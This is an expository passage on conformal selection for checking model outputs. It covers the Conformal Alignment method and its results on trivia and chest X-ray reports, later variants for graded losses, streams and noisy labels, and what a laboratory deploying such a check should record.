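Typicality tests are still useful alongside conformal selection, because its guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the labelled ones. A foreign species breaks that assumption, so a laboratory can use a typicality test to remove atypical cases first. To keep the guarantee for the remaining cases, it should fix the cutoff on separate data and apply it to both the reference cases and the new ones.

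### Conformal Alignment

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply conformal selection to the outputs of language models and other large models. "Alignment" here means that an output meets a criterion chosen by the user, such as agreement with an expert's answer. The method has five steps:

1. Collect prompts with reference answers, run the model on them and record which outputs meet the criterion.
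2. Divide these prompts at random into a training part and a reference part.
3. On the training part, fit a predictor of whether an output meets the criterion.
4. Compute the p-value of each new output from the reference part.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and send the outputs it doesn't accept to a person.

The experiments used trivia questions and two older language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. For each question, the model generated 20 answers, and the predictor was based mainly on how much the answers agreed. Each experiment was repeated 500 times with 500 new questions.

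The share of wrong answers among the accepted ones stayed within the target. At a target of 5%, the method accepted about half of LLaMA's correct answers but almost none of OPT's. About a quarter of all LLaMA's answers and half of OPT's were wrong, so OPT's correct answers were harder to pick out. A simpler rule, which accepted an answer when the model's estimated probability that it was true was at least 95%, had a share of wrong answers above the target and accepted fewer correct ones.

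A few hundred labelled questions were generally enough. With 500, Gui and colleagues used 350 to build the predictor and 150 as reference cases, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/151. At a target of 5%, the procedure had to accept either at least 67 of the 500 new answers or none, so it couldn't accept just a handful of excellent answers from a poor model.

Gui and colleagues also tested the method on chest X-ray reports, where it again kept to its target but accepted a smaller share of the good outputs. The value of the guarantee depends on the criterion for a good output. A report met the criterion if an automatic labeller found that it agreed with the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. An accepted report could therefore still be wrong about two findings, and Gui and colleagues note that the labeller's scores can differ from human judgement. The trivia criterion was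 also loose, since it required only a certain overlap in wording with the reference answer.

### Graded errors, streams and imperfect labels

A report with one wrong finding is usually less harmful than one with five, but conformal selection treats an answer as simply right or wrong. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, allow the loss $L$ from relying on an answer to be any number between 0 and 1. From labelled reference cases, they compute a value $E \ge 0$ for each new case such that the expected value of $L \cdot E$ is at most 1. The user relies on the answer if $E \ge 1/\alpha$. Whenever that happens, $\alpha E$ is at least 1, so

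$$\text{expected loss from relying on the answer} \le \alpha \cdot \text{expected value of } L \cdot E \le \alpha,$$

counting the loss as zero if the user doesn't rely on it.

This limits the total loss. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and 1,000 cases, the expected total is at most 20, so the user could rely on 40 answers with an average loss of 0.5. Bai and Jin therefore offer a second version that limits the average loss per accepted answer. Limiting the total suits someone who can tolerate a fixed amount of error, such as a hospital that plans around 50 predictions a day, while limiting the average suits someone who wants every accepted answer to come from a reliable group. They also extend the method to cases where the mix of inputs changes and the change is known or estimated.

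Neither version guarantees how many answers the user can accept. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) raises this objection to methods based on such values, and aims to bound the risk, the acceptance rate and the usefulness of the decisions together. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) notes that conformal selection can have low power, and proposes a version based on likelihood ratios.

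The false discovery rate is an average over many batches, so the share of wrong answers in one batch can exceed it. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on that share that hold for all cutoffs at once, so the user can look at several cutoffs before choosing one.

Users may also have several criteria, or need decisions before a batch is complete. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the guarantee when an output must meet all of several conditions, or any one of them. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) adapts Conformal Alignment to answers that arrive one at a time, and updates the reference set as people report which answers were right. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) also handles a stream of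 language-model answers, using 400 labelled questions for the predictor and 400 as reference cases.

All these methods need correct labels, and experts make mistakes. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) corrects for errors in the reference labels but proves control of the false discovery rate only in the limit of many reference and new cases.

### What to record

A laboratory that puts such a check into use should record enough for someone else to repeat the test and question the decision:

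- the reference cases, with their sources, dates and number, and how many patients they came from;
- the versions of the model and the score, including the numerical precision;
- the threshold, the date on which the laboratory fixed it, and the number of cases it expected to test;
- the false-alarm rate on fresh typical cases, and the power against each kind of foreign case it tried;
- the error rates among typical and atypical cases, with the number of cases behind each rate and the definition of an error;
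- the assumed costs of errors and reviews, and the resulting break-even error rate.

The record should not give a single detection rate for all foreign cases, because nobody has a representative sample of them. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) makes this point and shows that a lower bound is sometimes possible. In its example, a vehicle component is meant for use in Germany, half of all out-of-scope uses occur abroad, and a check detects 99% of the uses abroad. The check then detects at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses, even if it misses all the others.

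For each new case, the laboratory should keep the p-value, the model's answer, the action taken and, once known, the correct answer. If technicians review only atypical images, the laboratory will never learn the correct labels of typical ones, and its estimated 4% error rate for them will go out of date, so it should also send a random sample of typical images for review. Reviewing 5% of them adds 45 reviews per 1,000 cases. Using the costs above, the net cost is only 9, because the reviews also prevent errors. After 10,000 cases, the laboratory would have 450 new labels and would expect 18 errors among them if the rate were still 4%, or 36 if it had risen to 8%.
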